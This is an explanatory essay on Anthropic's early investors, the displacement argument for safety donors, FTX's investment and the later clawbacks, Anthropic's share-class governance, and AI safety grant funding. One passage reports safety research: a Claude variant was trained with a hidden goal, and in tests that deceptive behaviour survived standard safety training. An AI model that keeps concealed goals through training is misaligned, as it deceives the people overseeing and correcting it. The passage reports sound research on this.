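Years before Musk tried to change OpenAI through the courts, Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left to start a competitor. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy there, went with him, and at least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). People who knew the founders told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety.

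Their company, Anthropic, announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (Anthropic, 2021). None of the named investors was a venture capital firm. Tallinn has since made billions of dollars on paper from this investment, but he thinks the strategy behind it failed.

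### The investors and what they got

Tallinn met Amodei regularly while Amodei worked at OpenAI. Semafor says that Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there but gave OpenAI nothing. However, OpenAI's list of new donors in 2018 includes him, and OpenAI is more likely to be right about who gave it money. Accounts also differ on who approached whom in 2021. Semafor says Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) says Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn, among others. The second version helps Tallinn's case a little, because it means Amodei had other people to ask.

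Moskovitz was connected to the founders through Open Philanthropy and its head, Holden Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband. According to one account, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. NDTV Profit says the investment came through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement, a better source, names Moskovitz himself.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a Swiss nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Less is known about the other two. AI Business describes McClave only as "Infotech's James McClave". Schmidt chaired Google's parent company while Amodei worked at Google, but Google was so large that this is weak evidence that they knew each other.

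Reports of Anthropic's valuation in the round also differ. PitchBook, which collects data on private investments, gives $461 million, the figure that Singh and NDTV Profit use. Äripäev gives $623 million. A third reported figure is $550 million before the new money, or $674 million with it. If the first two figures include the new money, outside investors bought a minority stake of 27% at the lower valuation or 20% at the higher one.

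Tallinn did not take a board seat. He wanted it to go to someone he trusted, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser got the seat, and in July 2023 Vox described him as the Series A shareholders' representative on a board of four, with Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Anthropic already planned to let a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, fill his seat once the company reached certain milestones. Muehlhauser stepped down in May 2024, so the first investors had their own director for about three years at most.

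It is harder to establish who attended board meetings as an observer, and when. Moskovitz attended as one at some point. In April 2026 Hsu, relying on an AI system, suggested to Tallinn that he had a permanent observer seat, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected this. Anthropic's general counsel told Vox that the board and some observers had chosen the Trust's first members, so the company had observers by 2023. If Tallinn or Moskovitz was one of them, helping to choose those trustees may have been his most lasting use of his access.

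### The displacement argument

Suppose Tallinn invests *I* dollars in a company, aiming to "displace money that doesn't care." If other investors would have supplied a share *d* of that sum without him, the company has only (1 − *d*) × *I* more than it would have had.

Forbes estimates that he paid about $60 million for his Anthropic shares over the first two rounds, according to CzechCrunch. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, so the values in this table are only illustrations.

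| Share others would have supplied (*d*) | New capital for Anthropic | Other investors' money displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $6 million | $54 million |
| 0.5 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 0 | $60 million | $0 |

Tallinn paid for $60 million of extra computing and salaries if nobody else would have supplied the money, or $6 million if other investors would have supplied nine-tenths of it.

His profit is the same in every row because he owns the same shares, and this matters to his defence of investing in a technology he fears. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His shares gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work will most need money. He admits that the policy works badly if AI advances extremely quickly, because he can't easily turn shares in a private company into grants.

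The formula leaves out what happens to the displaced money. At *d* = 0.9, Tallinn's investment displaces $54 million from other investors, who may put it into a different AI company. If they put all of it into a competitor, AI development as a whole would gain the full $60 million.

It also leaves out a lead investor's influence on other investors. If Tallinn's presence persuaded others to invest $20 million that Anthropic would not otherwise have raised, he added $26 million at *d* = 0.9, more than four times the figure in the table.

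A high *d* also doesn't show that Tallinn displaced investors who don't care about safety. If he had said no, Moskovitz or another donor from the same circle might have bought his shares. Anthropic would then have had nearly the same budget and a shareholder with nearly the same worries, so Tallinn's investment would have done little good or harm.

### Whether Anthropic had other offers

Tallinn is confident that Anthropic could have raised the money without him and Moskovitz. He thinks it would have raised a similar amount, perhaps at a better price. He says prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capitalists backed several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. By his account, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. The size and terms of any rival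 offers that Amodei found at Tallinn's request are not public.

Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they feared its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over sales made it a bad investment. Singh reports that no venture firm led a round until Spark did in 2023, and that Iconiq, which led a $13 billion round in 2025, had earlier turned the company down. Daniela Amodei has recalled that investors did not find AI especially exciting in 2021.

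Tallinn's expectations also count against him. NDTV Profit reports that people familiar with the investment told CNBC he did not expect it to be profitable. A fund that has to earn a return for its clients has less reason to make an investment that even a sympathetic donor does not expect to profit from.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the refusals may have come in 2022 and 2023, when Anthropic wanted far more money and had to compete with ChatGPT. Newcomer also reports that no venture firm owns more than 2% of Anthropic today, and that the company told investors it wanted to keep them below that level. Anthropic therefore lacks large venture investors partly by its own choice.

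Anthropic could probably have raised much of the $124 million elsewhere in 2021, but on terms its founders would have disliked, such as more control for investors and an earlier product. Tallinn's *d* therefore seems to be above 0 but below 0.9. His money also gave the founders time. Anthropic could tell its first backers that it would focus on research at first, whereas DeepMind's investors were asking about products within a few years.

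### Whether the investors changed any decision

Tallinn's influence was publicly tested in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn said he was disappointed.

Tallinn does credit Anthropic with restraint. He told Semafor that the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited in order to deal with safety concerns. In 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in that decision, Tallinn, who lives in Estonia, said not directly. He explained that as Anthropic's board has grown, each stakeholder has had "less and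 less voice", and that events now move so fast that they are hard to follow for anyone who isn't in town.

Board discussions are confidential, so Muehlhauser may have changed decisions that outsiders have never heard about. But nobody has publicly identified one, and Tallinn has claimed very little influence despite several opportunities to do so. He once told Äripäev, as quoted by CzechCrunch, that he bought shares in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. By that standard the investment worked, since he says he gets on well with the people who run the leading companies.

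Investing could also have had the opposite effect and made him reluctant to criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to have silenced him. In 2023 he told a reporter he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing the company's work, even though he had led its first funding round.

### Whether their names attracted staff and money

Tallinn accepts that being able to point to investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he isn't sure it did. One reason to think it did is his remark in an interview with Hsu that many good researchers understand that AI could get out of hand, and so have less respect for a leader who dismisses the danger. He saw some evidence of this in the billions Mark Zuckerberg spent to hire AI researchers for Meta.

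If he is right, a reputation for safety is worth a lot of money to a laboratory, and a well-known safety donor adds to that reputation by investing. The founding team is poor evidence for this effect, though, because most of its members had worked together for years and already knew why they were leaving OpenAI.

The early investors' names probably meant more to people who shared their views than to venture capitalists. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* cites a CNBC report that effective altruist circles helped bring in much of Anthropic's early capital. The second round, in 2022, fits that description, since Sam Bankman-Fried led it and Tallinn invested again. Anthropic planned to spend the $580 million on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", meaning much larger experiments than the first round could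 fund.

Spark invested a year later, and Anthropic gave Razavi a board seat as part of the deal. By then ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot, which explains the venture firm's interest better than Tallinn's reputation does.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its prospectus. The first round was less than a thousandth of that, but it was important because it came in 2021, when Anthropic needed money to train the models that later attracted the other investors.

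### Tallinn's verdicts

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because another laboratory might increase competition and speed up development.

In the same 2023 interview, he said that "Plan A failed". He complained that the companies' leaders were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other laboratory he had seen. But he no longer thought that careful companies could keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train any new model.

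By April 2026 he was slightly more hopeful about the companies. He told Hsu that the delay of Mythos was the first serious counterexample to his view that they would not regulate themselves. He hoped one company's restraint would take some pressure off the others, and he noted that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis had called at Davos in January for some kind of slowdown. He still believed that a company that slowed down alone would drop out of the race. He had shifted his own efforts to legislators and then, after making little progress with the Trump administration, to building public demand for rules.

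Tallinn can think his plan failed without thinking he should have refused to invest. He has said that a world in which he had declined doesn't seem obviously better to him, though he allows that the difference may still appear.

### A third competitor

His critics think the difference has already appeared. DeepMind and OpenAI were competing by 2021, and a third laboratory gave both another reason to hurry. On this view, safety donors should have refused to fund Anthropic and discouraged researchers from joining it.

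Some people in Tallinn's circle chose not to invest in Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who proposed a form of digital money ten years before Bitcoin, declined an opportunity because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn accepts this as a fair criticism. He says that he also hesitated because he worried about signalling approval, and that he discussed this around that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

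The case for a boycott and Tallinn's defence both depend on whether venture capitalists were ready to replace the donors' money. If they were, a boycott would have produced a similar company with owners who cared less about safety. If they were not, it might have delayed Anthropic by a year or more, or prevented it. The critics' argument therefore requires a low *d* and Tallinn's a high one, and the evidence is not clear enough to establish either.

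Anthropic's founders argue that safety research needs a company like theirs. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, told Vox that such research is "very, very bottlenecked" by a lack of chances to experiment on the most advanced models. He said his fifteen years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that theorists need contact with something real.

Vox reported on the plans for one of these experiments in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, intended to build a version of Claude with an ordinary public goal, such as helping its user, and a hidden one, such as saying "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, in which people compare a model's answers and reward the model for the kind they prefer. If the hidden goal survived, the standard method could not be trusted to remove deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume that it would survive,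 because training might easily remove such crude deception. In January 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues reported that hidden behaviour of this kind had survived standard safety training in several of their tests.

That was a useful warning, and outside researchers would have struggled to run the same tests on a commercial model whose owner kept its inner workings private. This is a reason to give safety researchers access to advanced models, but Anthropic also sells its models. An existing laboratory could have provided that access if it had wanted to, and no new competitor would have been needed. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and evidently did not expect it to give safety enough priority.

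Vox also noted that the argument is convenient for a company that wants to raise billions. In a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years and predicted models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy".

Anthropic's prospectus partly supports both sides. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company says in it that it chose not to develop image and video generators, which would have made money, so that it could use its computers for research and safety. But according to a close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals. By the newsletter's count, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing. The newsletter's conclusion is that Anthropic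 will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

So far, the evidence that Anthropic does valuable safety research is stronger than the evidence that its existence has made other laboratories more careful. The donors who funded its first round risked their money in the hope of both.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divided its ordinary shares into five classes before its stock market listing in November 2026. Financial Express gives the main terms from the prospectus.

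| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | 49.9% of the vote on general matters, shared among all holders |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote on ordinary matters |
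| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on a few special matters |

Founder LLC belongs to the seven co-founders. Each founder who still works at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the LLC's single share, and the majority decides. While all seven remain, any four of them can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. The share keeps its 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock.

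They own much less of the company than they control. The seven have about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some options and shares they have yet to receive. At the offer price of $83, those were worth $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's total value of about $1.5 trillion.

According to The Straits Times, the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the other three, two of whom are Dario and Daniela Amodei. Founder LLC has more than half the votes for those three seats, so the founders can fill them all without support from public shareholders or anyone else.

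The Trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they do not profit if the company releases a model too early. In 2023, Vox described it as something like a kill switch and noted that the first five trustees came disproportionately from effective altruism. One of them was Paul Christiano, who had already left OpenAI. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, now chairs the Trust, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

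The newsletter also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters with their Class E shares, and the number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This favours staff who have pledged a lot of their wealth, but they still work for the people the Trust is supposed to check.

KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Its committee for nominating directors therefore does not have to be fully independent, and Daniela Amodei sits on it.

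The founders' special share begins to lapse when two or fewer of them, or of their successors, remain in Founder LLC. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic or selling too much stock, among other reasons. Once the special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

These rules give an early investor almost no formal power. Forbes estimates that Tallinn holds about 188 million shares, roughly 1% of the company. Since all Class A holders share 49.9% of the general vote, he has about half a per cent of it, or slightly more because Amazon's and Google's shares don't count. Even if every other Class A holder who isn't a founder voted with him, they would lose.

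In 2021 Tallinn and Moskovitz helped the founders avoid investors who might have pushed them to put profit before safety. Anthropic's structure now protects the founders from such pressure, but equally from investors who want them to slow down.

### What Tallinn's shares are worth

Forbes values Tallinn's 1.15% stake at $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he paid, according to CzechCrunch. This is an estimate because his exact holding is not public, and he declined to comment to CNBC. Some reports have exaggerated how much he invested. Rzeczpospolita, for example, says he invested $124 million, which was the size of the whole first round.

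The estimate's two main numbers do not quite match, because 1.15% of $1.5 trillion would be about $17 billion. Ámbito dates the 1.15% to a private funding round in May 2026, when the stake was worth $11.1 billion. New shares issued since then would have reduced the percentage, which probably explains the mismatch. The earlier dilution was much greater. If he had put the whole $60 million into the first round, it would have bought him 10% to 13% of the company, depending on which of the two reported valuations is used.

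Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly made his stake worth about $21 billion. Five days later they traded below $83. Ámbito reports that some shareholders who own more than 0.5% of the company cannot sell all their shares for up to a year.

CzechCrunch reports that Tallinn has donated about $150 million so far for work on AI safety, biological threats and other existential risks. His Anthropic shares are worth about a hundred times that. He has not yet announced what he will do with them.

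## The collapse of FTX as a donor and investor

Anthropic's Series B funding round in 2022 raised $580 million, more than four times as much as its Series A. About $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. That year he also began funding the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants for work on existential risk and other long-term problems. The money for both came from a business that was secretly spending its customers' deposits. After FTX failed in November 2022, charities had to return grants they had received in good faith, while Anthropic kept the whole $500 million.

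### The Future Fund

The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, ran it with four colleagues. One was William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to the idea of earning money to give it away.

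By late June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The EA Forum puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million. The difference may be because the June total includes investments and probably some money promised but not yet paid.

AI received more grants than any other subject but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. AI's share varied widely depending on who chose the grants.

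| Who chose | Grants and investments | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside regrantors and recommenders | 168 | $31 million | $11 million (35%) |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million (19%) |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million (7%) |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also on the fund's staff, announced the regranting scheme with Beckstead in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). The scheme gave independent people their own budgets for making grants, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The trial began with 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, along with over 60 people who could recommend grants but had no budget. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours.

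A regrantor who works on AI may know a promising student whom a central office would never find. But the fund paid regrantors partly by how much they gave away, which gave them a reason to approve grants. It also kept most of their names private to protect them from flattery and applications written to suit their tastes. That made it hard for anyone without friends in the movement to know whom to ask. Outsiders could use the open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted about 4% of them. Staff thought the call went somewhat worse than expected and had no plans to repeat it soon.

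The scheme spread decisions among more than a hundred people, but every one of their budgets depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

### The Anthropic investment

Anthropic's announcement of the round, quoted in the forum post *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, names six investors. Three were Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison (who ran Alameda) and Nishad Singh (FTX's head of engineering). The other three, Jaan Tallinn, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had also invested in the first round.

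Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that the $500 million bought 13.56% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Dilution had reduced the stake to roughly 8% by 2024, and some reports give this later figure as the original stake.

Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety. But Amodei had also seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. When FTX failed, the forum poster asked whether FTX might hold more than half the votes in Anthropic, and who would get them. Because the shares had no votes, the bankruptcy could not give a new shareholder control of the laboratory.

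FTX's investment in Anthropic is harder to defend as a safety measure. Before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, Anthropic had announced $704 million of investment, about 71% of it from FTX. Tallinn's argument that he displaced other investors' money applies poorly to FTX, because venture firms were turning Anthropic down and few safety donors could have invested that much. Google did, however, invest about $300 million around the end of 2022, so Anthropic might have raised part of the sum elsewhere, perhaps a year later. Bankman-Fried probably did more than any other safety donor to enlarge Anthropic's early budget.

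### November 2022

Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in early November and found that $8 billion was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

Groups still waiting for money promised by FTX had perhaps already hired people because they expected it. Those that had received their grants could not be sure of keeping them, so the cautious course was to leave the money in the bank, which could stop a project almost as effectively as not receiving the grant.

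Some grantees found other funders. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but it also paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much stricter to be in making grants. Groups that had never dealt with FTX now competed with its former grantees for less money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants from many donors' gifts, gave $200,000 to Manifold, a prediction market that FTX had supported. The grantmaker praised Manifold's software team in the fund's *April 2023* (2023), then added in June that he had become more confused about the grant's value.

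Other projects returned on a smaller scale. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI, but it closed before awarding them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a similar contest with $225,000 in total prizes.

### Why charities had to repay

A clawback is the recovery of money that a bankrupt firm paid out before it failed. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can reverse payments from the two years before the filing if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent at the time and received much less than fair value in return. They do not have to show that the recipient did anything wrong.

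Gifts are especially exposed to recovery in bankruptcy because the giver gets nothing in return. The law partly protects charitable donations by individuals, but not donations by companies. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, so every Future Fund grant fell within the two-year period in which payments can be recovered.

A charity that received $200,000 from FTX and spent $150,000 of it on salaries can still owe the full $200,000. Its employees can generally keep their pay because they worked for it. Similarly, Anthropic could keep the $500 million it received from FTX because it had given FTX shares in exchange, which FTX's bankruptcy estate could sell.

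The largest known repayment by a charity came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Effective Ventures reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that it had paid $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It said the money had come either from FTX itself or from donors who knew it would fund the settlement, so no other donor's gift would go to FTX's creditors.

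The British Charity Commission put the British charity's repayment at $4,246,503.16. habryka, in *habryka's quick takes*, thought the Commission's account conflicted with Effective Ventures' own. The amounts, at least, seem compatible. Subtracting the Commission's figure from Effective Ventures' leaves almost exactly $22,540,000, a round number that suggests it was the American charity's part of the same total.

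The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money after settlement talks, according to its forum notice. Without waiting for a claim, the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, said in November 2022 that it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that FTX's new managers were investigating payments of $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group.

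Grantees could argue against repaying because they had acted honestly and had already done the work, but the customers had acted honestly too and had never agreed to give anything. The case for repaying is strongest for unspent money. A researcher who had lived on a small grant for six months might have had to go into personal debt to repay it. FTX's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that suing the smaller groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical.

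### Who bought the Anthropic shares

FTX's stake in Anthropic became much more valuable during the bankruptcy. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion. The court approved a sale of FTX's stake in February 2024, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

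In March, FTX agreed to sell 29.5 million Anthropic shares, about two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* names ATIC Third International Investment as the largest buyer, with 16.6 million shares for $500 million. The Abu Dhabi company is associated with Mubadala, a state investment fund, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid about $100 million. FTX reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers.

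The Block reported that funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million, but Blockworks reported a little over $44 million. The lower figure is right, because the funds bought nearly 1.5 million shares at $30 each.

By June FTX had sold the remaining 15 million shares for about $452 million to buyers including the investment firm G Squared. The two sales brought in $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

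The proceeds from the Anthropic sale went into the pool for FTX's creditors. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to distribute $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). The sale supplied about 8% or 9% of that. FTX estimated that most customers would receive at least 118% of their claims, but the plan valued those claims at their dollar value when FTX collapsed. A customer who had kept one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of about $16,900 and could expect about $19,900, but a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time of the approval.

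### What the shares would be worth now

Dilution would have reduced FTX's original 13.56% stake in Anthropic to about 2.5% by now. Multiplying the original percentage by Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion at its listing gives $203 billion, which is far too high an estimate of what the stake would be worth.

iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* (2026) avoids the problem by counting shares instead of using a percentage. FTX had 44.54 million. Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026), so the same holding would now be 445.4 million shares.

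| Date | Shares | Price per share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2021–22 | 44.54 million | $11.23 | $0.5 billion |
| Sale by the estate, 2024 | 44.54 million | $30 | $1.34 billion |
| Offer price, November 2026 | 445.4 million | $83 | $37.0 billion |
| Close on the first day of trading | 445.4 million | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

The last figure already allows for later dilution, contrary to Minfin's warning, because the market price reflects how many shares exist. Minfin also warns, correctly, that a seller that large would have pushed the price down, might have owed tax, and would still be subject to a lock-up.

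The estate sold at a split-adjusted $3 a share, and the offer price was about 28 times that. Bankman-Fried treats the gap as proof that FTX could have repaid everyone. In March 2026 he complained on X that the lawyer who put FTX into bankruptcy had called the Anthropic stake worthless and then sold it for $1.3 billion.

The courts have rejected this as a defence. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. It held that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return it, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic.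 Förlorade 372 miljarder*. He appealed to the Supreme Court in September.

The estate's decision to sell also looks reasonable given what people knew in 2024. The price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, and two dozen buyers accepted it. Holding out for more would have risked customers' money a second time while they waited to be paid. The estate could perhaps have offered them a choice between cash and a claim on the shares. The later gain went to the buyers who kept their shares.

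### What the movement's leaders knew

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz carried out dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that any employee, trustee or project leader had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

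Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that former Alameda staff had warned MacAskill and other leaders about Bankman-Fried as early as 2018. They had described him as dishonest and negligent in running the firm, though none claimed to have foreseen a fraud on this scale. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that he had been deceived. His account is consistent with Mintz's finding and with Time's report that he had reasons to be wary.

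No charity could have audited FTX, and professional investors with far better access also missed the fraud. The venture firm Sequoia Capital wrote off more than $200 million. But a charity can limit its exposure to a donor without proof of a crime. Amodei acted on his doubts and still received the full $500 million. MacAskill and Beckstead went to work for Bankman-Fried's fund while they were trustees at Effective Ventures, which took money from the fund. Even if they stayed out of decisions about FTX, this left fewer senior people who could question the relationship without also questioning a colleague.

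A charity can't protect itself by issuing non-voting shares. It can ask for a grant in full at the start to avoid relying on a promise, but it then has more to lose in a clawback. Taking the money in instalments reduces that exposure but risks losing the later payments, and only money from other funders protects against both risks.

### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures adopted stricter checks on donors, hired more in-house lawyers and changed how its two charities worked together. It also decided to break up and make its projects independent. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers advice service 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. The projects shared legal entities, so a claim over one project's FTX grant could threaten money meant for the others. As independent organisations, they no longer share that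 risk, but each has to pay for its own lawyers and accountants.

The damage to the movement's reputation also reached people who had never taken FTX money. Bankman-Fried had been one of the best-known examples of someone who earned a fortune to give it away, so his conviction gave critics a simple argument against the idea. KSL reports that effective altruism's ideas are now recovering in the technology circles that expect to profit when AI companies go public.

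Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity with ties to the movement, told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That was difficult in AI safety, where many of the groups that lost FTX money turned to Open Philanthropy and became dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna instead.

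## How AI safety grants are decided, and who decides them

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, which advises Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided about 72% of the AI safety grant money that Manifund could trace. Longview Philanthropy, which advises several other rich donors, came second with about 11%. A group that Coefficient turned down could apply elsewhere, but all the other funders together gave less than half as much.

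Coefficient's staff look for projects and recommend them to the donors. The main alternative is the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to divide Jaan Tallinn's money. SFF's evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and software uses these estimates to calculate the grants.

### Who gives how much

Manifund compiled the figures below from public pages and private messages. Those for 2026 are what it expected on 1 November.

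| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Both figures include other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate; includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 2026 is a target |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 2026 is a maximum and includes animal welfare |
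| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Target |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Includes other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11 million | Partly Coefficient's money |
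| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million | Estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Includes other funders' grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Called the Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026 |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

Manifund's 72% is fairly close to the share implied by Coefficient's own figures. Manifund combined two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). Counting only the AI fund lowers the share to 67%, but Coefficient's public database leaves out some grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), which would make its share 69%. Its description of that sum doesn't mention AI policy.

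Coefficient's expected share for 2026, about 54%, is much less certain. The $1 billion figure comes from a post by Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient employee who once sat on Anthropic's board, and includes money for all catastrophic risks. By 1 November Coefficient had published or announced about $481 million in AI grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. If it gave no more, and every other funder met its forecast, its share would be 36%.

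Other funders may well miss their forecasts. Longview has taken down the page announcing its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but had not published a list of them by November. Without the Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's expected share rises to 62%.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes small grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Astralis and Macroscopic are working together on a call for proposals worth about $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), and both might count that money. These overlaps come to less than 2% of the 2026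 total.

A more important limitation is that the table lists organisations instead of donors. Moskovitz also gave $29 million through SFF in 2026 and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform. If all of Coefficient's money came from him and Tuna, their expected share would be about 56%. Tallinn's contributions to the same two funds come to about $44 million, or 2.4%. Moskovitz and Tuna will not run out of money soon. In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

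### Staff who look for grants

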